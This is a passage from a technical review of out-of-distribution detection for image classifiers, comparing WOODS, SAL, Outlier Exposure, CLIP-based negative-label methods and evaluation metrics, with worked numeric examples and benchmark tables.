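The classifier's softmax output provides an estimate of e. Labelled data alone cannot provide g, because they contain no unknown inputs, but a wild sample can. Let r be the wild density of an input divided by its ID density. The mixture formula behind WOODS says that r = (1 − π) + π · g, so

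g = (r − 1 + π)/π

If an input is 1.9 times as dense in the wild data as in the labelled data and π = 0.1, then g = (1.9 − 1 + 0.1)/0.1 = 10.

To estimate r, Narasimhan and colleagues add an output to the network and train it to tell labelled inputs from wild ones. WOODS fixes the false alarm rate on known inputs, so it does not need π. Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the share of all inputs, known or unknown, that the system rejects, so they need g itself.

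Suppose that mislabelling a vehicle costs 5, rejecting one costs 1, accepting an unknown object costs 9, and 10% of the inputs are unknown. Multiplying each cost by the share of inputs it applies to gives 4.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, so the rule is to reject an input if 5e + g > 1.

| Picture | e | r | g | 5e + g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
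| Car in sunshine | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 | accept |
| Blurred van | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.5 | reject |
| Dark shape at dusk | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 1.2 | reject |
| Deer | 0.02 | 1.90 | 10 | 10.1 | reject |

The classifier is as confident about the deer as about the car in sunshine, but about 53% of wild inputs that look like this deer are unknown (0.1 × 10/1.9). The expected loss is 0.53 × 9 + 0.47 × 0.02 × 5 ≈ 4.8 for accepting such a picture and 0.47 × 1 ≈ 0.5 for rejecting it. Chow's rule, which rejects at e > 0.2, would accept the dark shape, and so would a test of the density ratio alone, which rejects at g > 1.

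### A wrong guess of π

If the operator takes π to be 0.05 in this example, the deer's density ratio comes out as 19 instead of 10. At a guess of 0.2 it is 5.5. The guess also affects the weights, because they depend on how common unknown inputs are. These are the values of the rejection score, with the limit still at 1:

| Picture | π guessed as 0.05 | π correct (0.1) | π guessed as 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
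| Car in sunshine | −0.37 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| Blurred van | 1.03 | 1.50 | 2.63 |
| Dark shape at dusk | 0.69 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Deer | 9.10 | 10.10 | 12.48 |

The system can safely reject the deer at any of these guesses, because the errors in its ratio and in the weights nearly cancel. Decisions about the other pictures depend more on the guess. With a guess of 0.2, the system rejects even the clearest pictures of cars. With a guess of 0.05, it accepts the dark shape, and the car's density ratio becomes −1. That value is impossible, so the operator could at least tell that the guess is too low.

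Narasimhan and colleagues estimate π from inputs that are certain not to resemble any unknown one. For these inputs g = 0, so r = 1 − π, and averaging r over them gives the ID share. In their experiments they used a random set of ID images, which works only if known and unknown inputs do not overlap. If π is 0.10 and a fifth of the unknown inputs fall where known ones also occur, the average of r over ID inputs is 0.92 instead of 0.90, and the estimate of π is 0.08. With complete overlap, the average is 1 and the estimate is zero, however many unknown inputs the sample contains. This agrees with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that a wild sample gives no useful upper bound on π without further assumptions.

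Operators can avoid much of the damage by adjusting the threshold until the system rejects a chosen share of inputs, as Narasimhan and colleagues do. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived a similar rule independently, but they require the system to accept at least a share t of ID inputs. With c as the weight on accepting unknown inputs, their score is

e(x) + [c · t/(1 − c)] · g(x)

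The share of unknown inputs in deployment does not appear in this formula. If an operator calculates g from wild data with the wrong π, the density ratio still gets too much or too little weight, but the threshold corrects the constant error that made the system reject every car. Franc and colleagues also extended the earlier result on detection by proving that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can learn the combined rule from ID data alone.

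### Results on CIFAR-100

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their rule with CIFAR-100 as the known data and unknown images as half of the test set. They gave accepted unknown images a weight of 0.75 and mislabelled known ones 0.25, and averaged the resulting cost per accepted image over all rejection rates. Lower is better:

| Unknown test images | Softmax | SIRC | Combined rule, no wild data | Combined rule, wild data from the same source | Combined rule, wild data from a different source |
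|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.289 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.199 | 0.305 |
| LSUN, original | 0.323 | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.215 | 0.187 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.218 | 0.249 |
| Average | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.271 | 0.212 | 0.255 |

The version without wild data replaces the density ratio with a score from the trained network, the same score that SIRC uses in this table. Each average is the mean of the five results.

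Wild data from the same source gave the lowest average cost. Most of the gain came from the data, not the rule. A detector trained with the same loss but a simpler way of deciding what to reject averaged 0.229. When the wild data came from a different source (random web images), the rule did worse on house numbers than the version without wild data. The two columns do not isolate the effect of the source, though, because unknown inputs made up 10% of the wild sample in one and 90% in the other.

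The advantage disappeared when unknown images were rare. With web images as the wild data and only 1% unknown images in the test, the combined rule's cost was 0.062 to 0.065 across all five collections, and the softmax threshold's was 0.063 to 0.065. Outlier Exposure did worse, at 0.082 to 0.085. When so few images are unknown, almost all errors are mislabelled known images, which the softmax threshold already handles well.

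Adding the two terms also requires a density ratio on roughly the right scale. On ImageNet, without wild data, Narasimhan and colleagues used the size of the network's features as a substitute for the ratio. The combined rule then did worse than SIRC on all eight collections, although both methods used the same two scores. They conclude that the quality of the ratio estimate limits how well the rule performs.

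In another test, the "unknown" images were noisy copies of CIFAR-100 images. The rule trained on wild data scored 0.185, against 0.359 for softmax, where lower is better. But these images belong to known classes, and the score penalises the system for accepting them even when it labels them correctly. The lower score is therefore an advantage only if the operator wants to reject unfamiliar-looking images of known classes, such as a car in the snow.

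### Testing detectors on actual failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to this way of scoring in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. The stated goal of most papers on OOD detection is to prevent a classifier's errors, but they test whether a detector can tell which dataset an image came from. Such a test can penalise a detector for accepting a photo of a car in snow that the classifier labels correctly, and it rewards the detector for accepting a photo of a car in sunshine that the classifier calls a truck.

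They propose measuring the errors that remain after rejection. Their measure, AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve), ranks inputs by confidence, calculates the error rate among the accepted ones at every possible threshold, and averages these rates. It counts an accepted unknown input as an error. They compared methods from four research fields on camera traps, hospital slides and standard image collections, including corrupted images and new classes. These are some results for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, written as average error rates:

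| Test inputs | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, no shift | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Pathology slides, unseen hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. Detection scores did best on new classes that looked very different from the known ones, and even there the Mahalanobis score did not always win. On covariate shifts, softmax was clearly better.

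Jaeger and colleagues also found that other studies may have underestimated softmax because of rounding. At the usual 32-bit precision, many top probabilities round to exactly 1, so the detector cannot rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

AURC has a flaw too, because a few very confident mistakes can decide a comparison. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that an error's contribution depends on its place in the confidence ranking. Among 100 inputs, an error on the most confident one adds 0.052 to the AURC, while an error on the fiftieth adds 0.007. The paper proposes AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the accepted ones. The same two errors then add 0.010 and 0.005.

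One argument for detection is that softmax estimates only the error term in the optimal rule, not the density ratio. Softmax does poorly on some new classes, which is a reason to add the density ratio while keeping the error term for the cases it handles well. Jaeger and colleagues did not test any detector trained on outliers or wild data, so their results do not show how well such detectors catch failures.

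Their criticism of the tests does apply to work on wild data, which mostly reports FPR95 and classification accuracy separately. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, WOODS had an FPR95 of 11.5% and an accuracy of 74.8%. Given 900 known and 100 unknown images, it would accept about 12 of the unknown ones. It would also mislabel about 227 of the known ones, and since it would reject only 5% of known images, it could reject at most 45 of those. It would therefore accept at least 182 mislabelled known images, about 16 for every unknown image it accepted.

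### What a classifier's features can reveal

Li and colleagues object instead that training a network only on known classes does not push it to learn what separates them from anything else. In their most informative experiment, they estimated how much of a detector's error comes from this by fitting a linear classifier to the features of each of four networks trained on ImageNet, using labels that marked which images were unknown. No real detector has such labels, so this "oracle" approximates the best that any detector could do with those features. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder unknown images from the known ones, because the features did not contain enough information.

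Much of the remaining error came from features that did not help detection. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others. Larger networks reduced the problem only slowly. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, no detector using its features could reduce the error to 5%.

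Scores based on class probabilities also mix uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether an input is new. ImageNet pictures that contain several objects get uncertain predictions although they are known inputs, and these scores separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. However, an operator who wants to avoid errors may still want to reject an ambiguous known picture. The combined rule therefore uses separate terms, e and g, for ambiguity and novelty.

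One possible reply is that faulty benchmarks exaggerate the failures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint, describes a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The training data included memos, the supposedly unknown class, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Removing the memos and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911. But such a leak does not explain the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran checked 24 standard benchmark pairs and found the warning sign of a leak in only one, which he attributes to two very similar datasets. After the correction, a classifier with labels for the unknown inputs still did better than every detector without them.

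Li and colleagues say that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This requires the ratio g, the density of unknown inputs divided by that of known inputs, and not just the density of known inputs. For example, suppose a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for known inputs and on 2 for unknown inputs. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among known inputs, but g is about 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. A detector trained to tell wild inputs from labelled ones can learn this difference. It can also learn new features, whereas a post-hoc score can use only the features the classifier already has.

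The objection applies more strongly to SAL because its filter relies on a classifier trained only on known classes, so it misses unknown inputs that this classifier labels with high confidence.

Training on examples of unknown inputs also helps a classifier recognise only unknown inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "unknown" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A wild sample has the advantage that its unknown inputs come from where the classifier is used, but it still goes out of date.

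Li and colleagues also found that Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%, even though the outliers came from a separate collection. The danger is greater with wild data, because the sample that the network learns to reject can include the shifted images, as it did when WOODS lost accuracy on the noisy photographs.

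## Tests outside the original benchmarks, from 2023 to 2026

Most of the published results for WOODS, SCONE and SAL come from their developers, who also chose the datasets and tuned the rival methods. Two broad comparisons of detectors omit all three methods but include Outlier Exposure (OE), whose results depend heavily on how closely its training outliers resemble the test images.

### Outlier Exposure on a common benchmark

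*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. The team included Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, who also worked on SAL, so the comparison was not entirely independent of SAL's developers. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. For the full ImageNet-1K, they mainly used a ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights).

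The researchers divided the unknown test images into near out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are hard to detect, and far OOD images, which are easier. For the CIFAR datasets, near images show other objects, while far ones show digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet, they sorted the image collections by how well detectors did on them.

OE trained on photographs from other ImageNet classes, and the researchers excluded every class that appeared among the unknown test images. An earlier version of the benchmark had allowed such overlaps, which turned detection into ordinary classification of familiar classes. These are some of the results, with near AUROC before far AUROC:

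| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
| Energy score | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 |
| VOS | 0.877 / 0.908 | 0.809 / 0.813 | 0.825 / 0.910 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.848 / 0.890 |

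OE beat every post-hoc score on near images, by seven points on CIFAR-100 but only about one on ImageNet-200. On far images, it led only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200's far images, it scored below the softmax baseline and almost five points below ASH, a post-hoc method that removes most of the network's activations before scoring. The training outliers were photographs of objects, like most of the near images, so OE seems to have helped most when the test images resembled its training outliers.

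VOS, which generates outliers from the network's own features, performed almost the same as the plain energy score. The method most similar to wild-data training in the comparison was UDG, a clustering method that Jingkang Yang, Haoqi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021. On ImageNet-200, UDG's AUROC was 0.743 on near images and 0.821 on far ones, both below softmax, and its classification accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training. UDG's main strength is that it can find images of known classes in an unlabelled set and return them to the classifier, but the comparison barely tested this because the outlier set contained no known classes.

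Post-hoc scores did not transfer reliably either. ASH was the best post-hoc score on ImageNet-1K, with an AUROC of 0.957 on far images, but it scored 0.753 on near images for CIFAR-10, almost 13 points below softmax. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting. They did not test outlier training on ImageNet-1K, because outlier images that do not overlap with the test classes are hard to find at that scale.

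Some of the gains on ImageNet-1K came from AugMix, an augmentation method that was not designed for detection. Training with it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822 and slightly improved classification.

### Known objects in the test sets

A test image from another dataset can still show a known class. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the places collection before using them as unknown images for CIFAR. They did not measure how much these images had distorted earlier results, but one can roughly estimate the effect from the definition of FPR95.

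Suppose a share h of the supposedly unknown images shows known classes, and a detector treats them like any other known image. It accepts 95% of them, and the test counts each one as a miss:

measured FPR95 = (1 − h) · true FPR95 + 0.95h

If h is 10%, a detector with a true FPR95 of 5% has a measured FPR95 of 14%. Even a perfect detector has a measured FPR95 of 9.5% and an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 1. A detector that recognises the source of an image, perhaps from its sharpness or compression, can reject the hidden cars along with everything else from that source. Its measured FPR95 is then 0%, which ranks it above the detector that an operator should prefer.

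The stationary tests of WOODS and SAL are especially prone to this problem because the wild data and the test images come from the same collection. The network can learn features that identify the collection and ignore what the pictures show. This would raise its score if any known objects were left in the places collection, which accounted for almost 90% of SAL's average lead over WOODS-alt.

Zhang and colleagues also excluded the resized version of LSUN, because its images contain obvious processing artefacts that make them trivial to detect. The WOODS and SAL experiments used it as one of their five collections, so the two methods' near-perfect results on it do not show that they can recognise unfamiliar objects.

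### Outliers that do not resemble the test images

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by researchers in Hong Kong and Oxford in the 2025 volume of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, compares OE with ordinary training on small and large datasets. With a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 as the known data and 300,000 random images as outliers, OE raised the softmax score's average AUROC across six test datasets from 0.934 to 0.986.

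The gain disappeared when the researchers trained a network on some classes of Tiny ImageNet and tested whether it could detect the others as unfamiliar. OE's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.798 for ordinary training. New classes from the same dataset have the same image quality and style as the training images, so the detector has to rely on differences in content.

For the large-scale test, the researchers used a ResNet-50 and took the highest raw class score as the detection score. They tried two outlier sets, photographs of places and YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. Unknown classes came in an easy and a hard group, depending on how much they resembled the known ones. Each cell gives the AUROC for the easy group, then the hard one:

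| Known data | Ordinary training | OE with places | OE with web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.803 / 0.751 | 0.824 / 0.756 | 0.794 / 0.726 |
| Birds | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.792 / 0.738 | 0.752 / 0.703 |
| Cars | 0.940 / 0.822 | 0.910 / 0.787 | 0.840 / 0.713 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 / 0.826 | 0.884 / 0.792 | 0.742 / 0.666 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.841 | 0.810 | 0.742 |

Outlier Exposure (OE) helped slightly on ImageNet when its outliers were images of places, and made detection worse in every other case. Millions of varied photographs hurt detection more than a narrower collection did, so variety alone did not make up for a poor match. The averages printed for OE, 0.808 and 0.711, do not match the eight entries.

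To find the cause, the researchers measured the distance between the features of each unknown test image and those of its nearest training outliers. Detection got worse as this distance grew. The closest matches to an unknown image were usually outliers in the CIFAR tests, but often were not in the large-scale tests.

An operator needs examples of the unknown inputs to calculate this distance, and a wild sample contains them. The result therefore supports collecting data where the classifier is used. It does not show that WOODS or SAL would succeed on these larger datasets, because the comparison included no training on wild data.

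OE also did worse on outlier-aware accuracy, which takes the classifier's mistakes into account. An accepted input counts as correct if its label is right, and a rejected input counts as correct if it comes from outside the training distribution and the classifier would have mislabelled it. With softmax as the score, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over all thresholds was 0.661 for ordinary training and 0.623 for OE with web photographs.

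### WOODS on apple leaves

Shah tested WOODS itself on a more specialised task, recognising diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The dataset has 15,675 images in five classes, of which scab is the largest (31% of the images) and powdery mildew the smallest (8%). Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using 8,527 of the images.

The wild sample combined 1,505 other leaf images with 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. Unknown inputs made up about half of the sample. OE and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 pictures as clean outliers in training. The unknown test images showed flowers, cars and textures from three collections that Shah had not used in training, so the test was non-stationary.

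| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | none | 0.415 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 93.4% |
| Independent sigmoid outputs | none | 0.794 | 0.751 | 0.844 | 94.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | clean | 0.826 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | clean | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 92.3% |
| WOODS | unlabelled mixture | 0.762 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 91.6% |
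| Extra "unknown" class | clean | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 94.4% |

On the leaf images, WOODS improved on the softmax baseline but did much worse than energy fine-tuning, which was trained with the outliers labelled. WOODS did not have these labels, but in the original CIFAR-100 experiments it had a slightly lower FPR95 than energy fine-tuning when half of the wild images were outliers.

Methods that used no outliers also matched or beat WOODS on flowers. One used an independent sigmoid output for each class. These outputs need not add up to one, so a flower can get a low value for all of them. Shah also used the unchanged baseline network to measure the distance from each image to its five nearest training images in feature space. This post-hoc score reached an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, so ordinary training had preserved useful information that the softmax score did not capture.

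The simplest use of the clean outliers worked best. Shah added a sixth class for unknown inputs and trained the network starting from its ImageNet weights. The network then separated all three test collections from the leaves almost perfectly. Shah treats this result as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because the method needs labelled outliers from the start. But OE and energy fine-tuning need the same outliers, so a developer who has them has good reason to try the extra class first.

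Half the inputs in the test sample were unknown, which already favoured WOODS, because it gets worse as unknown inputs become rarer. Shah suggests that WOODS would do better in deployment, where wild data may contain a larger share of unknown inputs, but for many operators the share is more likely to be smaller.

### When the penalties run away

WOODS needed some changes before it would train. It increases its penalty weights, β, when the network exceeds its limit on false alarms or classification loss by too much. In Shah's early runs, one of these weights grew beyond 20. Validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of known leaves rose from about −8 towards zero, the threshold for rejection.

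Shah attributes the problem to an overly large step size for the multiplier λ. Each breach of the limit made λ overshoot, which led to another breach and increased β again. With a growth factor of 1.5, one of the settings in the original method, eight breaches in a row raise β from 1 to about 26.

Shah made training stable by

- reducing the multiplier's step size from 0.1 to 0.001,
- loosening the false alarm limit from 5% to 10%,
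- capping β at 5, which the original method does not do.

The changes also weaken enforcement of the limits. The study trains for 25 passes through the data by default. If false alarms stay 7 percentage points above the limit throughout, and λ changes once per pass as in the original algorithm, λ rises by only 0.001 × 0.07 × 25 ≈ 0.002. The cap on β keeps it from compensating, so the network could settle at a false-alarm rate above the limit.

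Shah writes that the growth of β made the wild-data term dominate training. This is puzzling because both limits protect the labelled leaves, so a heavier penalty should have pushed their energies down, away from the threshold. The collapse may have involved an implementation error as well as a poor setting, so WOODS may not always need these changes.

The study has other limits. It is a preprint by a single author, who trained every model on one Apple M2 processor and searched only a few settings for each method. The small search could have hurt WOODS more than OE, because WOODS has many interacting settings. Shah did not test SCONE, because alterations stronger than those already used in training distorted the leaves beyond recognition.

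The softmax baseline's AUROC on flowers is also uncertain, because it is 0.415 in the results table but 0.58 in the text. Since 1 − 0.415 = 0.585, one of the two may come from a score with its sign reversed. If 0.58 is right, WOODS improved on the baseline by about 18 points instead of 35. This does not affect the comparison with energy fine-tuning.

### Networks trained on a single kind of picture

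In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why a leaf classifier has trouble rejecting images of cars. They call a dataset single-domain if all its images are of one general kind, such as leaves, satellite pictures or tissue slides. Every image in a leaf dataset shows a leaf, so recognising leaves does not help the network tell scab from rust, and training does not favour keeping that information.

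They express this as a theorem. Let x be an image, y its class and z the features that the network calculates from it. Let x_d be the properties that identify the domain, which they assume are independent of those that identify the class. Mutual information, I(a; b), measures how much a reveals about b. In an idealised form of training, the network minimises

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

so it keeps as little information about the image as possible while still being able to predict the class. (This β is a fixed weight, unrelated to the penalty in WOODS.) If z contains everything needed to predict y, the minimum has I(x_d; z) = 0. Any information about the domain would increase the left-hand term without improving the prediction.

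Real networks do not compress their features this thoroughly, so the theorem describes a tendency. Yang and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets, including leaf diseases, food, satellite images and tissue. They withheld a third of the classes in each dataset to serve as unknowns from the same domain. They used images of digits, textures, scenes and everyday objects, along with chest X-rays, as unknowns from other domains.

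The table gives their average results for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ten of the datasets. The figures are false alarms, meaning the share of known images that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones:

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
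| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The pretrained features come from DINOv2, a vision model trained on a wide range of images, which the researchers used without fine-tuning. They separated leaves from cars or digits almost perfectly, but were the worst at detecting new classes within a domain. The domain filter rejects images that are too far from the training images in DINOv2's feature space, then passes the rest to a detector that uses the fine-tuned network.

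The filter's threshold lets 99% of the training images pass, so it adds at least about 1% false alarms. The filter also fails when the training data contain odd images. In a dataset of rocks, which the table's averages exclude, such images loosened the threshold so much that false alarms for other domains stayed at 52.5%. A stricter threshold, which 98% of the training images passed, reduced them to 27.9%.

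The experiments show that fine-tuned networks often detect other domains badly, but they do not prove that the domain information is gone. The Mahalanobis score had less than half as many false alarms as softmax with the same network, and nearest neighbours helped Shah's baseline too, so some of the information survives. The failure also varies with the unknown images. For a classifier of colon tissue, softmax had false alarm rates of 3.3% on chest X-rays, 38.2% on handwritten digits and 96.1% on textures. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for digits, but this is the average over all the outside collections.)

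Training on outliers can counteract the collapse, because learning to tell leaves from everything else then helps to reduce the loss. This may be why Shah's extra class worked so well on cars, textures and flowers. A pretrained filter does much the same without outliers or wild data. A new disease on an apple leaf is harder to detect. In tests by Yang and colleagues, every detector still had average false alarm rates of about 60% or more on unknown classes from the same domain.

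### Detection with words instead of wild images

Some large pretrained models connect pictures with text, so a developer can describe unknown inputs in words without collecting examples. CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the image. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without further training.

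An early detection method, MCM, uses only the names of the known classes. NegLabel adds negative labels, which are words unrelated to any known class, and measures how much better the known names fit the image. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, give its score, which for one group of negative labels is

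S(x) = K(x) / [K(x) + N(x)]

Let h be the similarity between the image and a word, scaled to sharpen the differences. K(x) is the sum of exp(h) over the known names, and N(x) is the same sum over the negative labels. A low S suggests an unknown input. NegLabel splits the negative labels into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores.

Suppose the known names are "car" and "truck" and the negative labels are "deer" and "sofa". A car in the snow might have scaled similarities of 6, 3, 0 and −2 with these four words. Then K = 403.4 + 20.1 = 423.5 and N = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so S is 0.997. A picture of a deer with similarities of 0, −1, 5 and −2 scores 0.009.

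NegLabel takes its words from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and keeps those that CLIP places far from the known class names. This selection can let through a synonym of a known class name. If the list also contained "automobile" and "lorry", with the same similarities as "car" and "truck", N for the snowy car would rise to 424.6 and its score would fall to 0.50.

Peng and colleagues correct for such words with the same mixture model that WOODS applies to images. They treat the word list as a mixture in which a share τ of the words matches a known class. The average of exp(h) over true negative labels is then

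(average over all words − τ · average over matching words) / (1 − τ)

In the example, the four words average 106.2, τ is 0.5 and the matching words average 211.8. The formula gives (106.2 − 105.9)/0.5 ≈ 0.57, which is the true average for "deer" and "sofa". Using it restores the snowy car's score of 0.997.

The developers do not know which words match, so they estimate that average by adding a little noise to CLIP's representations of the known names. They also set τ by hand, because estimating it would require labelled data. The correction is exact only if τ is right and the noisy names behave like real synonyms. In the example, a τ of 0.6 would give a negative average, which is impossible. Peng and colleagues report that results on ImageNet changed little over a wide range of τ values.

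With ImageNet-1K as the known data and photographs of nature, scenes and textures as the unknown images, the average FPR95 was 43.9% for MCM, 25.4% for NegLabel and 22.4% for the corrected version. Among the methods that required training, the best in the comparison had 23.0%. The choice of words mattered much more than the correction. With a list of common English words instead of WordNet, NegLabel's FPR95 rose to 48.1% and the corrected version's to 42.8%.

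Peng and colleagues also replaced the known images with covariate-shifted ones. The table gives the average FPR95 for the same unknown images:

| Known images | MCM | NegLabel | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 43.9% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| New photographs of the same classes | 55.6% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Sketches | 70.1% | 27.4% | 26.1% |
| Art and other renditions | 76.7% | 20.6% | 18.4% |
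| Photographs that classifiers often mislabel | 80.9% | 43.2% | 38.7% |

(One of the entries behind the sketch average is printed as 68.46%, but only 38.46% fits the average.) Negative labels made detection much more robust to changes in style, the main danger for WOODS. But FPR95 is computed with a new threshold for each row, chosen so that 95% of the shifted images pass. An operator who sets the threshold on ordinary photographs might still reject many sketches of known objects. The experiment also does not measure the accuracy of CLIP's labels.

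These results suggest that a classifier of everyday objects may not need wild data when its unknown inputs have common names. But Peng and colleagues did not run WOODS or SAL on the same images, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Their unknown images were also fairly easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues place two of the four collections, nature photographs and textures, in their far group for ImageNet, and Peng and colleagues report no results for the near group.

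Specialised classes are harder for this approach. CLIP could reject a new leaf disease only if the word list contained a suitable name and CLIP had learned to recognise the disease. Yang and colleagues argue that models like CLIP lack the features to tell such classes apart without further training. Their evidence comes from DINOv2, which does not use text, and both DINOv2 and CLIP are older than the best current multimodal systems. Training on a wild sample requires no class names, but it helps only if the sample already contains the new disease.
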